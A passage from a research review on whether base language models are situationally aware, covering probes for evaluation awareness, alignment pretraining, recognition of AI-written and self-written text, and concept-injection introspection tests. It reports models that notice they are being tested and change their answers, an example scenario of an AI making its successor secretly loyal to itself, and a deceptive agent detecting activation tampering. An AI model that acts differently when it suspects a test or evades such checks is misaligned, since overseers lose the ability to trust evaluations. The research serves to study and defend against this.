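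Heidari and colleagues tried the probe on 100 user messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 100 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen user message. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At the best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 on every model and checkpoint, including both base models, while random directions scored about 0.5. The separation improved clearly after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

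The direction itself changed at the same point. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later checkpoints was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model, where 1 means identical directions and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. Among the later checkpoints, the similarity was at least 0.998. Fine-tuning therefore seems to modify a distinction already present in the base model. Some similarity is expected, though, because the later checkpoints start from the base model's weights and the probe uses the same 16 pairs throughout.

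Heidari and colleagues also measured how often the models wrote about being tested. Each checkpoint produced three continuations for each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 scored them from 0 (no sign of test awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of a suspected test), with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A looser version used a scale from 0 to 100 without that instruction. The table shows the percentage of outputs that scored 0.

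| Olmo 3 checkpoint | 7B, strict | 32B, strict | 7B, loose | 32B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 99.5 | 99.1 | 90.8 | 85.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.3 | 96.6 | 33.2 | 36.1 |
| After preference training | 97.5 | 96.2 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| Final reasoning model | 96.8 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 40.2 |

The two scales give very different scores for the later checkpoints, but the base models show the fewest signs on both. The strict scores are probably closer to the truth. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs from reasoning models that had scored zero on the strict scale and at least 75 on the loose one. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation, and most of the rest discussed the role or instructions in the prompt.

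However, the 32B base model received the top strict score for 12 of its 3,000 outputs (0.40%), while its later versions received it for two to four outputs each. Twelve outputs are too few to support a conclusion, and a base model may simply be writing about a character who suspects a test.

The probe did not predict which prompts would lead a model to write about tests. In the base models, the correlation between the two scores did not exceed 0.05 at any layer. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the test side during generation, the base models wrote about tests more often, and among the 32B checkpoints the base model responded most. We would expect this effect in a text predictor, because a prompt that mentions an evaluator makes text about evaluation more likely, and adding the same information directly to the activations should have a similar effect.

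In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tested five pretraining checkpoints on 444 harmful or manipulative requests. Even at the last checkpoint, only about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. Over the same period, the share of outputs with reasoning in the required format rose from 0% to 68%.

They also found a likely source for the increase after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data included DeepSeek-R1's answers to 6,735 safety prompts, and 21% of those answers mentioned that the request might be a test. Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, so the model was learning to imitate this text. The same could happen in a base model whose midtraining mix contains reasoning traces from other models, as Olmo 3's does. A base model that wrote "this may be a test" might then only be imitating those traces.

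### Benchmarks differ from chats in more than their purpose

Benchmark questions have numbered options, fixed layouts and school subjects, while messages to chatbots vary in subject and form. A probe that separates the two may have detected their layout rather than their purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this with the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B by varying format and purpose independently.

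Devbunova first trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and user messages of similar length. When an AI model rewrote user messages as exam questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the messages in a formal, academic tone without the exam layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than style.

A second probe learned from examples in which format no longer indicated purpose. It mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and labelled all the conversational test items as tests. However, the conversational items were the opening lines of dialogues from a collection called MuTual, and a single line of dialogue contains little to indicate that it comes from a test. The probe may have learned to recognise exam questions and MuTual dialogues as two separate categories that share only a label. Devbunova describes the conversational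 test items as an approximation.

Heidari and colleagues avoid the problem when they build their probe, because the two prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, but they don't avoid it when they test the probe. MASK prompts often assign a role, such as a shop manager whose boss wants customers to hear a false reason for a closure, while the WildChat sample contains no such system instructions. A direction derived from "You are talking to an AI evaluator" might respond to any prompt that sets up an artificial situation. The random directions don't rule this out, because they show only that an arbitrary direction won't work. Directions from other matched pairs, such as prompts about talking to a child or to an adult, would be a more useful comparison.

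One of their own results adds to this worry. They averaged the probe score over all prompt tokens in a post-trained Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters. At the middle and late layers, the scores for MASK prompts and for the other benchmarks were on opposite sides of the scores for user messages. If the probe's direction represented testing itself, all the benchmarks should have been on the same side.

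Nayan and colleagues also tested base models on Devbunova's data. When asked to classify the prompts, the base models they list scored about 0.5 on AUROC, from 0.498 for Qwen2 7B to 0.530 for Qwen2 0.5B. A probe of the models' internal activations did better, reaching between 0.67 and 0.75 at its best layer in five Gemma base models, almost the same as in the tuned versions. The networks therefore contain information that distinguishes the two groups of prompts even when format is no guide, although the objection about MuTual still applies.

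Another of their experiments shows that scores on questions about oversight depend heavily on clues in the prompt. They added an instruction to questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, asking for a reply in a fixed format and mentioning that someone would evaluate the reasoning. The Qwen2 7B base model then answered "test" far more often, which made it 54 percentage points more accurate on the test prompts and 70 points less accurate on the real-use prompts. This is a reasonable inference for a predictor, since text that mentions evaluation usually belongs to an evaluation.

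### Model size and instruction tuning

If situational awareness grew steadily with model size, results from small base models would offer little reassurance about larger ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) probed models from several families and concluded that awareness of evaluation grows as a power law in the number of parameters. But they usually had only one or two sizes from each family.

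In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC on the oversight questions rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. The signal was strongest in the last layers of most of the smaller models, but in much earlier layers of the largest. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, but a probe can't establish this because it only measures how easily information can be read out. The Qwen and Gemma models gave a usable answer to every question, which suggests they were instruction-tuned, so these results may not carry over to base models.

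Nayan and colleagues report results for base models and their tuned versions side by side. The table gives the best AUROC a probe reached on a subset of the oversight questions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.76 | 0.68 |
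| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The average is 0.72 in both columns, and the base models' scores don't consistently rise with size. These figures are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of 15 to 47 layers selects partly for chance. The average over all layers was between 0.49 and 0.66 for every base model in the table.

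Instruction-tuned models did better than base models when they had to give the answer themselves. Nayan and colleagues showed 37 models 500 conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. Tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. The tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.68 and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64, and their base versions scored close to chance. Human annotators had scored 0.82 in earlier work. Tuning may have helped partly because a tuned model follows the request to classify, which a base model may treat as text to continue.

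Some base models also behave differently when a prompt mentions the stakes. Nayan and colleagues put harmful requests in several frames and had another model judge the replies. The Qwen2 7B base model complied 30 percentage points more often when the request was part of a hypothetical situation. Across 35 models, most of them tuned, average compliance fell from 18% to 12% when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13% when it mentioned a grader. People who write about hypothetical crimes tend to go through with the story, so the type of document is enough to explain the Qwen2 result, even though it looks like a response to lower stakes.

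### Text about AI and expectations of AI behaviour

Pretraining text contains a lot about AI, from research on deceptive models to films about murderous computers. A base model predicting an AI assistant's behaviour will draw on this material. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the resulting distribution of good and bad behaviour, which a base model draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona.

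To measure this, the researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text without documents that discuss AI or hostile non-human minds, which had made up about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a difficult choice and take either the harmful or the responsible action.

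The test used 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not the situations in the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

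| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Responsible AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 6% on the textbook questions is the strongest result, because no document in the added text covered those scenarios. The effect also persisted after both models received identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about responsible AI systems chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

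The evidence that negative text does damage is weaker. With two options, a model that guesses will choose the harmful one 50% of the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may mostly reflect models with no firm expectation. It is also odd that the harmful examples had so little effect. They averaged about 2,800 documents for each article question, so a model that predicted what AI systems do in such documents should have chosen the harmful action far more than half the time. The multiple-choice format may be one reason. Tice and colleagues had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining, and a model that has learned to choose correct answers may lean towards the responsible option whatever it has read about AI.

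These expectations are compatible with the predictive-model story. If a prompt introduces an AI assistant, a predictor should draw on what people have written about AI assistants, as it would for any other kind of character, and it needs no belief about itself to do so. But the result affects the plan to use base models safely, because a prompt that leads the model to predict an AI will bring in whatever the training text suggests about AI behaviour. If a model later identified itself as an AI, it might also apply what it had already learned about AI systems to itself.

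### How much pretraining rewards self-location

Hubinger and colleagues expect pretraining to reward self-location very little. As a hypothetical example, if self-location reduced a model's loss by 0.5 nats on one token in every 100,000, its average loss would fall by 0.000005 nats per token. Almost any other improvement in prediction would reduce the loss more, at least until the model has exhausted those improvements.

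The Olmo 3 results are consistent with this. The base models distinguished test prompts from user messages, which helps with predicting text, and they rarely wrote about being tested. But this is weak support, because predicting text doesn't generally require a base model to state what it has inferred. The largest base model in these studies with a clearly documented training history has 32 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the leading commercial models.

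Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons of varying strength for expecting that models will eventually self-locate. They suggested that self-location could help a model predict how developers select training data. Yet a model can learn the results of that selection from the text alone, as OLMo 2 seems to have done when its implied present followed the verb tenses in its data. Machine learning papers and the actions of AI companies also seem predictable from general knowledge about models, which is how most human experts understand them. Examining its own workings would help a model only if it could find something there that the papers had not already described.

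Their suggestion about predicting the model's own output has become more relevant because training mixes now contain a lot of AI-written text. But most of it comes from other models, and a predictor can learn their style as it learns a novelist's, without identifying itself as the writer. Self-location would help prediction more if developers trained a base model on the output of its own earlier versions, whose habits and mistakes would resemble its own. Berglund and colleagues also suggest that a model with a detailed picture of the AI industry might come to include itself in that picture without being rewarded for it, because this makes the picture more accurate even if it never improves a prediction.

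The method of Tice and colleagues could be adapted to test for self-location. Researchers would add training documents that identify the model being trained by its developer, size and data, and report that it answers a certain kind of puzzle in an unusual way. The test prompts would present such puzzles as ordinary web pages, with no mention of AI. The added documents would not help predict what a page's human author would write, so an unusual answer would suggest that the model had applied the description to itself. Training a second model of a different size, which the description would not fit, on the same documents would show whether the answers had merely become associated with the puzzles. Researchers would not need to train the models from scratch, since Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last tenth of base training produced most of the effect on behaviour.

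## Testing whether a base model recognises AI text, its own text and its own internal states

The plan to sample research from a base model is safest when the model predicts a human author. If the model infers that an AI wrote the document, it predicts what that AI would write, given whatever aims that AI has. So it matters whether a base model can distinguish AI text from human text.

This could become a problem even when the prompt looks human, because the context fills up with the model's own output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 1% chance that the author is an AI, and that every 100 tokens it generates are twice as probable from an AI as from a human. After 1,000 tokens, the odds have risen from 1:99 to about 10:1, so a good predictor would correctly favour an AI author, with a probability of 91%. This would not happen to a perfect predictor, but long passages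 from real base models drift away from human writing.

A model can infer that an AI wrote a passage without knowing anything about itself, just as a teacher can spot an essay written by ChatGPT. A model that recognises a passage as its own or observes its own internal states would be a bigger problem for the training story, since either ability could help it work out its situation.

### Human and AI authors

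*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared what six base models and their post-trained versions represent about a text's author with what they answer when asked. The models have 4 to 12 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 families.

The texts were in German and came from three collections: 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each collection contained human texts and AI-written counterparts on the same topics. The students' chat messages had never been published, and the newspaper articles were apparently not available in digital form, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

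The prompt contained a text and a request for a one-word answer, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). Laubrock subtracted the log probability of "Mensch" from that of "KI" and averaged the result over both orders of the options. The resulting score for each text should be higher for AI texts.

Laubrock summarised the scores with a measure of sensitivity called d′. If A is the AUROC, here the share of AI–human pairs in which the AI text has the higher score, then

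d′ = √2 × z(A),

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If A is 50%, d′ is 0, and the scores don't separate the two groups at all. A share of 76% gives a d′ of 1, and 92% gives 2. If A is 24%, d′ is −1, which means that the model tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias towards answering "human" can't produce a negative value, because it lowers every text's score by the same amount.

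Probes of the models' activations separated the groups well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats (about 83% of pairs ranked correctly), 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. But a classifier that used only word frequencies did as well or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats. The probes had therefore picked up ordinary differences in vocabulary and style, and detecting these doesn't require the network to have a concept of AI authorship. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats backwards (d′ of about −0.5), so features that mark a newspaper text as AI-written can mark a group chat as human.

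The models' answers made little use of this information. The table gives their d′ with the same plain prompt before and after post-training.

| Model | Chats, base | Chats, post-trained | News, base | News, post-trained | Textbooks, base | Textbooks, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 | −0.72 | 0.48 | −0.34 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 | −0.81 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 1.64 | 0.68 |
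| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 | −0.80 | −0.36 | −1.01 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 | 0.28 | −0.14 | −0.45 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 | −0.70 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The base models' average d′ was 0.09, barely above chance, and only Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries did really well. Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that starts at chance, a fall of that size means the AI text gets the higher score in only about 40% of pairs. The decline appeared in 14 of the 18 comparisons and averaged 0.29 over three wordings of the prompt. Where developers had released checkpoints from each stage, most of the decline occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

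These figures describe how the models rank texts, but their actual answers distinguished less between texts. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The OLMo 2 base model answered "AI" for 89% of the chats when the options were in one order and for none when the order was reversed.

A base model that answers this question badly may still be predicting text well, because log loss rewards it for predicting what people write after such a question, and people are close to chance at spotting AI text. Putting 16 labelled texts in the prompt reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 cases on the chats, and the Gemma 3 4B base model went from −0.21 to 0.48. This improvement is what we would expect if the prompt serves as evidence about what the labels mean.

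How a base model continues a text matters more for the training story, and Laubrock's question doesn't measure that. A researcher could test this by giving a base model the first half of an AI-written article, then the first half of a human-written one on the same topic, and checking whether its continuations differ in the same way as the originals.

### Two thousand labelled texts

The information was easy to connect to the answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary assistant conversations, both with and without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of German news texts.

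| Test texts | Conversations only | With labelled judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen news from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 |

Performance on the chats got worse because the signs of AI authorship in news are misleading in chats. Across individual chats, the trained model's scores correlated at 0.68 with those of a news probe fitted to the original base model. Training on the labels seems to have linked the model's answer to features it already represented.

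A developer could produce the same effect by accident. If a midtraining mix included a few thousand questions about whether an AI wrote a passage, the base model might appear far more aware of AI authors than its predecessor, even though it represented much the same information. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data and found no requests to judge whether an AI wrote a passage, but 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true.

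### Negated statements

That difference may explain why post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, whose data are public. Laubrock asked the models to answer "True" or "False" to statements from 748 true and false pairs, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". With this many pairs, d′ cannot exceed 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
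| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Probes could tell true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, but the answers of four of the models did not reflect the difference. The figures for the two Gemma base models are less reliable, because these models put at most about a third of their probability on the two answer words.

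The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models seem to have ignored the word "not". In both models, a probe trained on simple statements, such as one placing Bokaro in India, ranked false negated statements above true ones. The probe's direction apparently tracks whether the city is in the country. Laubrock did not check whether the models' answers followed this direction on individual statements.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues assumes that pretraining leaves no easy way to lower the loss on familiar questions. The models that failed here did have an easy way, since a linear probe could detect whether a statement was true at the position where the model produces its answer. These failures fit the theory only if true-or-false questions about negated statements were rare in the pretraining text. Laubrock suspects that Qwen3 and OLMo 3 succeeded because their pretraining included instruction-like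 material. That is plausible, but OLMo 2's midtraining also contained instruction data, so the amount or kind of material must matter too.

A wrong or hesitant answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information. This also applies to questions about the model itself, which are probably even rarer in its training text than questions about Bokaro.

### A stated share of AI texts

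A user who wants a human author could tell the model that humans wrote most of the texts in an archive. Laubrock's third test used log-odds to measure how much such a statement changes the model's answers. If the stated share of AI texts rises from 50% to 90%, the log-odds of an AI author rise from 0 to ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so an ideal observer would add 2.20 to the log-odds for every text, whatever its style suggested. A model whose answer moves from 50% to 70% adds only ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, or 39% of that amount.

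In the experiment, the stated share of AI-written texts was either 20% or 80%, a difference of 2.77 in log-odds. The base models' answers shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of that difference. A model that gave a text a 20% chance of being AI-written would have gone up to between 23% and 50%, instead of 80%. After post-training, five of the six models shifted too far, by a total of 3.67 to 10.93, while OLMo 3's shift stayed at about 1.2. When Laubrock repeated the test on three of the base models with the human share named first, they again shifted too little.

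The comparison treats the log-odds between the two words as the model's real estimate, which is an idealisation for base models that put only about half of their probability on those words. Their log-odds also varied little between texts, so the stated share had a large effect relative to that variation. Even so, the result agrees with the coin-flip experiments, in which small base models made almost no use of a stated probability.

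Suppose a developer tells the model that humans wrote 99% of an archive. If the model starts from even odds, its log-odds for a human author should rise by 4.60. The best of these base models shifted by roughly half the correct amount. A shift of exactly half would give a 91% chance of a human author, which leaves a 9% chance of an AI author instead of 1%.

### Identifying authors with larger models

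Laubrock's base models are small, and much larger systems are now very good at this task. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested leading assistants on single texts, without tools. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public.

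In Laubrock's pilot work, four commercial models labelled at most 16% of the AI-written chats as AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written those chats, recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own messages respectively. The texts in the later study averaged 751 words, compared with 25 in the pilot, and its best models were newer.

All these systems were post-trained, so the results don't directly show what their base models can do. But much of the knowledge must come from pretraining. Opus 5.5 identified the author of 92% of the stories by writers it said it knew well, but of under 2% of the texts by people it said it didn't know. Across 61 models, accuracy at judging whether humans or AI had supplied a text's prose and ideas correlated at 0.94 with general capability. A large base model probably represents a good deal about who wrote its prompt, even if it would do badly when asked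 who the writer was.

That affects developers who date a document to an earlier year in the hope that the model will write as a human author. When Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, three leading models changed at most four of their verdicts about the prose, no more than when the same prompt was run twice. If base models respond similarly, a prompt that sounds like an AI will still suggest an AI author even if it is dated 1995.

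### Recognising its own text

In self-recognition tests, researchers ask a model whether it wrote a passage. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) had the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B write summaries and continuations of existing texts. They showed each model one passage at a time and counted how often the probability of "Yes" was higher after its own text than after a human's. Across four sets of texts, the chat model scored 52.3% to 65.8% and the base model 48.5% to 50.3%, where chance is 50%.

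In a version of the test that showed two texts side by side, the base model tended to attribute the longer text to someone else, even though its own texts were often longer. It scored better once Ackerman and Panickssery had cut all the texts to the same length. They argue that the chat model succeeds because it learned what its own writing is like during post-training, which the base model never went through.

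Even post-trained models often fail to recognise their own code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models could tell if they had written a piece of code, and balanced accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 58.2%. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 trials, while some other models answered "yes" for most of the code, so the answers mostly reflected a general tendency to claim or deny authorship.

A base model may not treat "did you write this?" as a question about itself. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, instead measured the entropy of a model's next-token predictions while it read various texts. If the entropy is lower on its own text than on similar text from other models, the model treats the two differently. Llama 3.1 70B showed this effect clearly after post-training.

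They also followed OLMo 3 32B through its training, comparing each checkpoint's entropy on its own text with its entropy on text from other models. The base model showed essentially no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Preference training extended the effect to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Among post-trained models, the effect was absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion, so the result for a 32-billion-parameter base model may not hold for much larger base models.

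G. and Lindsey explain why this pattern is to be expected: during pretraining, a model's outputs never become its inputs, so training doesn't reward recognising them. However, the Llama 3.1 70B base model does respond to how predictable its context is. Its entropy fell steadily as probable tokens accumulated when it generated text at a low temperature, but stayed about level at temperature 1. A predictor should behave like this, because a document that has been very predictable so far will probably stay that way. Someone who tested only low-temperature samples could mistake the falling entropy for self-recognition.

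A post-trained model that recognises its own text may be recognising a character more than a network. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write summaries as a librarian, a pirate and other characters. Answering as the Assistant, the same network gave an 89% probability of having written the librarian's summaries and 5% for the pirate's, although it had written both. It also claimed authorship of its base model's summaries about as readily as of its own. A base model has no default character of this kind, so it lacks the reference that the Assistant seems to use.

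### Injecting a concept

Answers to questions about a model's internal states are harder to score, because a model can imitate what people and fictional robots write about their inner lives. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this with a method called concept injection, which changes the model's internal state and checks whether its report changes too.

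To get a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The experimenter then adds this vector v to the activations h at some layer while the model works on an unrelated prompt:

h′ = h + αv.

Here α is the strength of the injection. If the activations were only two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and v were (0.2, −0.1), an injection with α = 4 would change them to (1.8, 0.1). In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that a thought may have been injected, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.

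Naming the injected concept is, on its own, weak evidence of introspection. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model could complete "I am thinking about" with "bread" without having detected anything unusual. A report counts as introspection in Lindsey's sense only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and was not inferred by the model from its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than express the state directly. Asking the model whether an injection took place tests that last requirement indirectly.

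When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20% of trials. It produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The base models Lindsey tested generally had fairly high false alarm rates, and none scored above zero after false alarms were subtracted.

This test needs to measure false alarms as well as detections, as results from the Gemma 3 27B base model show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model reported an injected thought in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection of moderate strength, and in 42.3% of trials without one. Its "yes" therefore carries no information about whether a thought was injected, even though the detection rate alone would suggest twice the ability of Opus 4.1.

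These answers are quite sensible for a text predictor. The usual prompt states that an injection happens in half the trials, so a model that can't detect the injection should have the AI character in the dialogue report one about half the time.

Injections can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes this bias in Llama 3.1 8B, comparing answers to the question about injected thoughts with answers to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so this bias doesn't explain that model's results.

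### How preference training produces detection

Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B's public checkpoints to find at which training stage detection begins. They also trained the model further under varied conditions, using 5,000 preference pairs for the variants that started from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. The table gives the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points.

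| Training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (official checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| Followed by DPO (official checkpoint) | +9.8 |
| DPO on the base model, without fine-tuning first | +8.4 |
| Fine-tuned model, further DPO | +14.4 |
| Fine-tuned model, trained only to imitate the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Fine-tuned model, DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
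| Fine-tuned model, DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Detection depended on training that contrasts a better answer with a worse one. Training the model only to imitate the better answers was not enough. The subject of the answers mattered little, since pairs from any one domain produced some detection, and detection persisted when any one domain was removed.

They then traced the mechanism in the post-trained Gemma 3 27B. Some features shortly after the injected layer respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that otherwise promote the answer "No". The base model lacked this circuit, which is stronger evidence than its answers alone, because a predictor's answers may only reflect what the character in the dialogue would say.

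Post-training also suppresses detection. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation direction that controls refusals, detection in the post-trained Gemma model rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that the model had learned to deny having thoughts or internal states.

Pretraining did not produce this ability, which supports the training story, but the support is weaker because so little further training was enough to produce it. The base model may already respond to disturbances somewhere in its activations, and preference training may only connect that response to an answer. That would resemble Laubrock's authorship results, but nobody has shown that it happens.

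### Signals that don't reach the output

*Latent Introspection*, by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), gives a reason for caution about negative results. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked about it, so the model could detect the concept only through stored traces of its earlier state. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

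The main model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which is post-trained, although the abstract's description of it as "a Qwen-32B model" might suggest a base model. The two larger models in the study are also post-trained, so the results don't contradict the finding that base models fail at this task.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. A strong signal for "yes" appeared late in the network, then weakened sharply in the last few layers. A test of only the final output can miss such a signal. The researchers don't know whether the weakening comes from pretraining or post-training, and they propose running the same procedure on a base model and its post-trained version. This comparison would also be useful for evaluating the training story, since base models have so far been judged mainly by their answers.

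It is also unclear what the successful models detect. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models notice an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept, and often guess common words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could recover most of their nine concepts from the Qwen model's activations, but accept that this may only show that the injected pattern persists. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel grant in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that models detect injections, but ask whether this requires a representation of the model's own states or just sensitivity to something irregular. In their tests, models that could detect injections did not reliably distinguish them from comparable changes to the input text.

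### Predicting its own answers and observing its own states

A model can predict its own answers without observing anything about itself. In the LoRA experiments on mathematics problems, models learned to predict the distribution of their final answers, and Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would get a question right. A network can make both predictions from the question alone, without representing that a particular language model will write the answers.

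Observing an internal state is different because the model's report must change when the state changes, even if the question stays the same. Concept injection tests this by changing the activations while keeping the text fixed.

Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used separate games to test 17 assistants for sensitivity to confidence and self-prediction. In the confidence game, a model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate, so it did best by passing on questions it was likely to get wrong. In the self-prediction game, the prompt said that the model's earlier answer was wrong, without showing it, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its earlier answer could avoid repeating it. Performance followed different patterns in the two games, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed, on both sets of questions, self-prediction that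 simpler strategies couldn't explain. Ackerman concludes that post-training plays a key role, so we can learn little about base models from these results.

The training story is compatible with a base model that predicts its own answers, and the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues makes this ability a condition of calibration. A base model that observes its own states is much harder to reconcile with the story. Training a model to predict human text gives it little reason to develop this second ability, so finding it would suggest that pretraining had produced more than a predictor. The ability could also help a deceptive agent notice when researchers are manipulating its activations to test it.

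Sensitivity to irregular activations alone would be less worrying, because base models already respond to surprising text, as they must to predict it. A base model that could distinguish tampering with its activations from an equally strange passage in its prompt would be much stronger evidence against the story.
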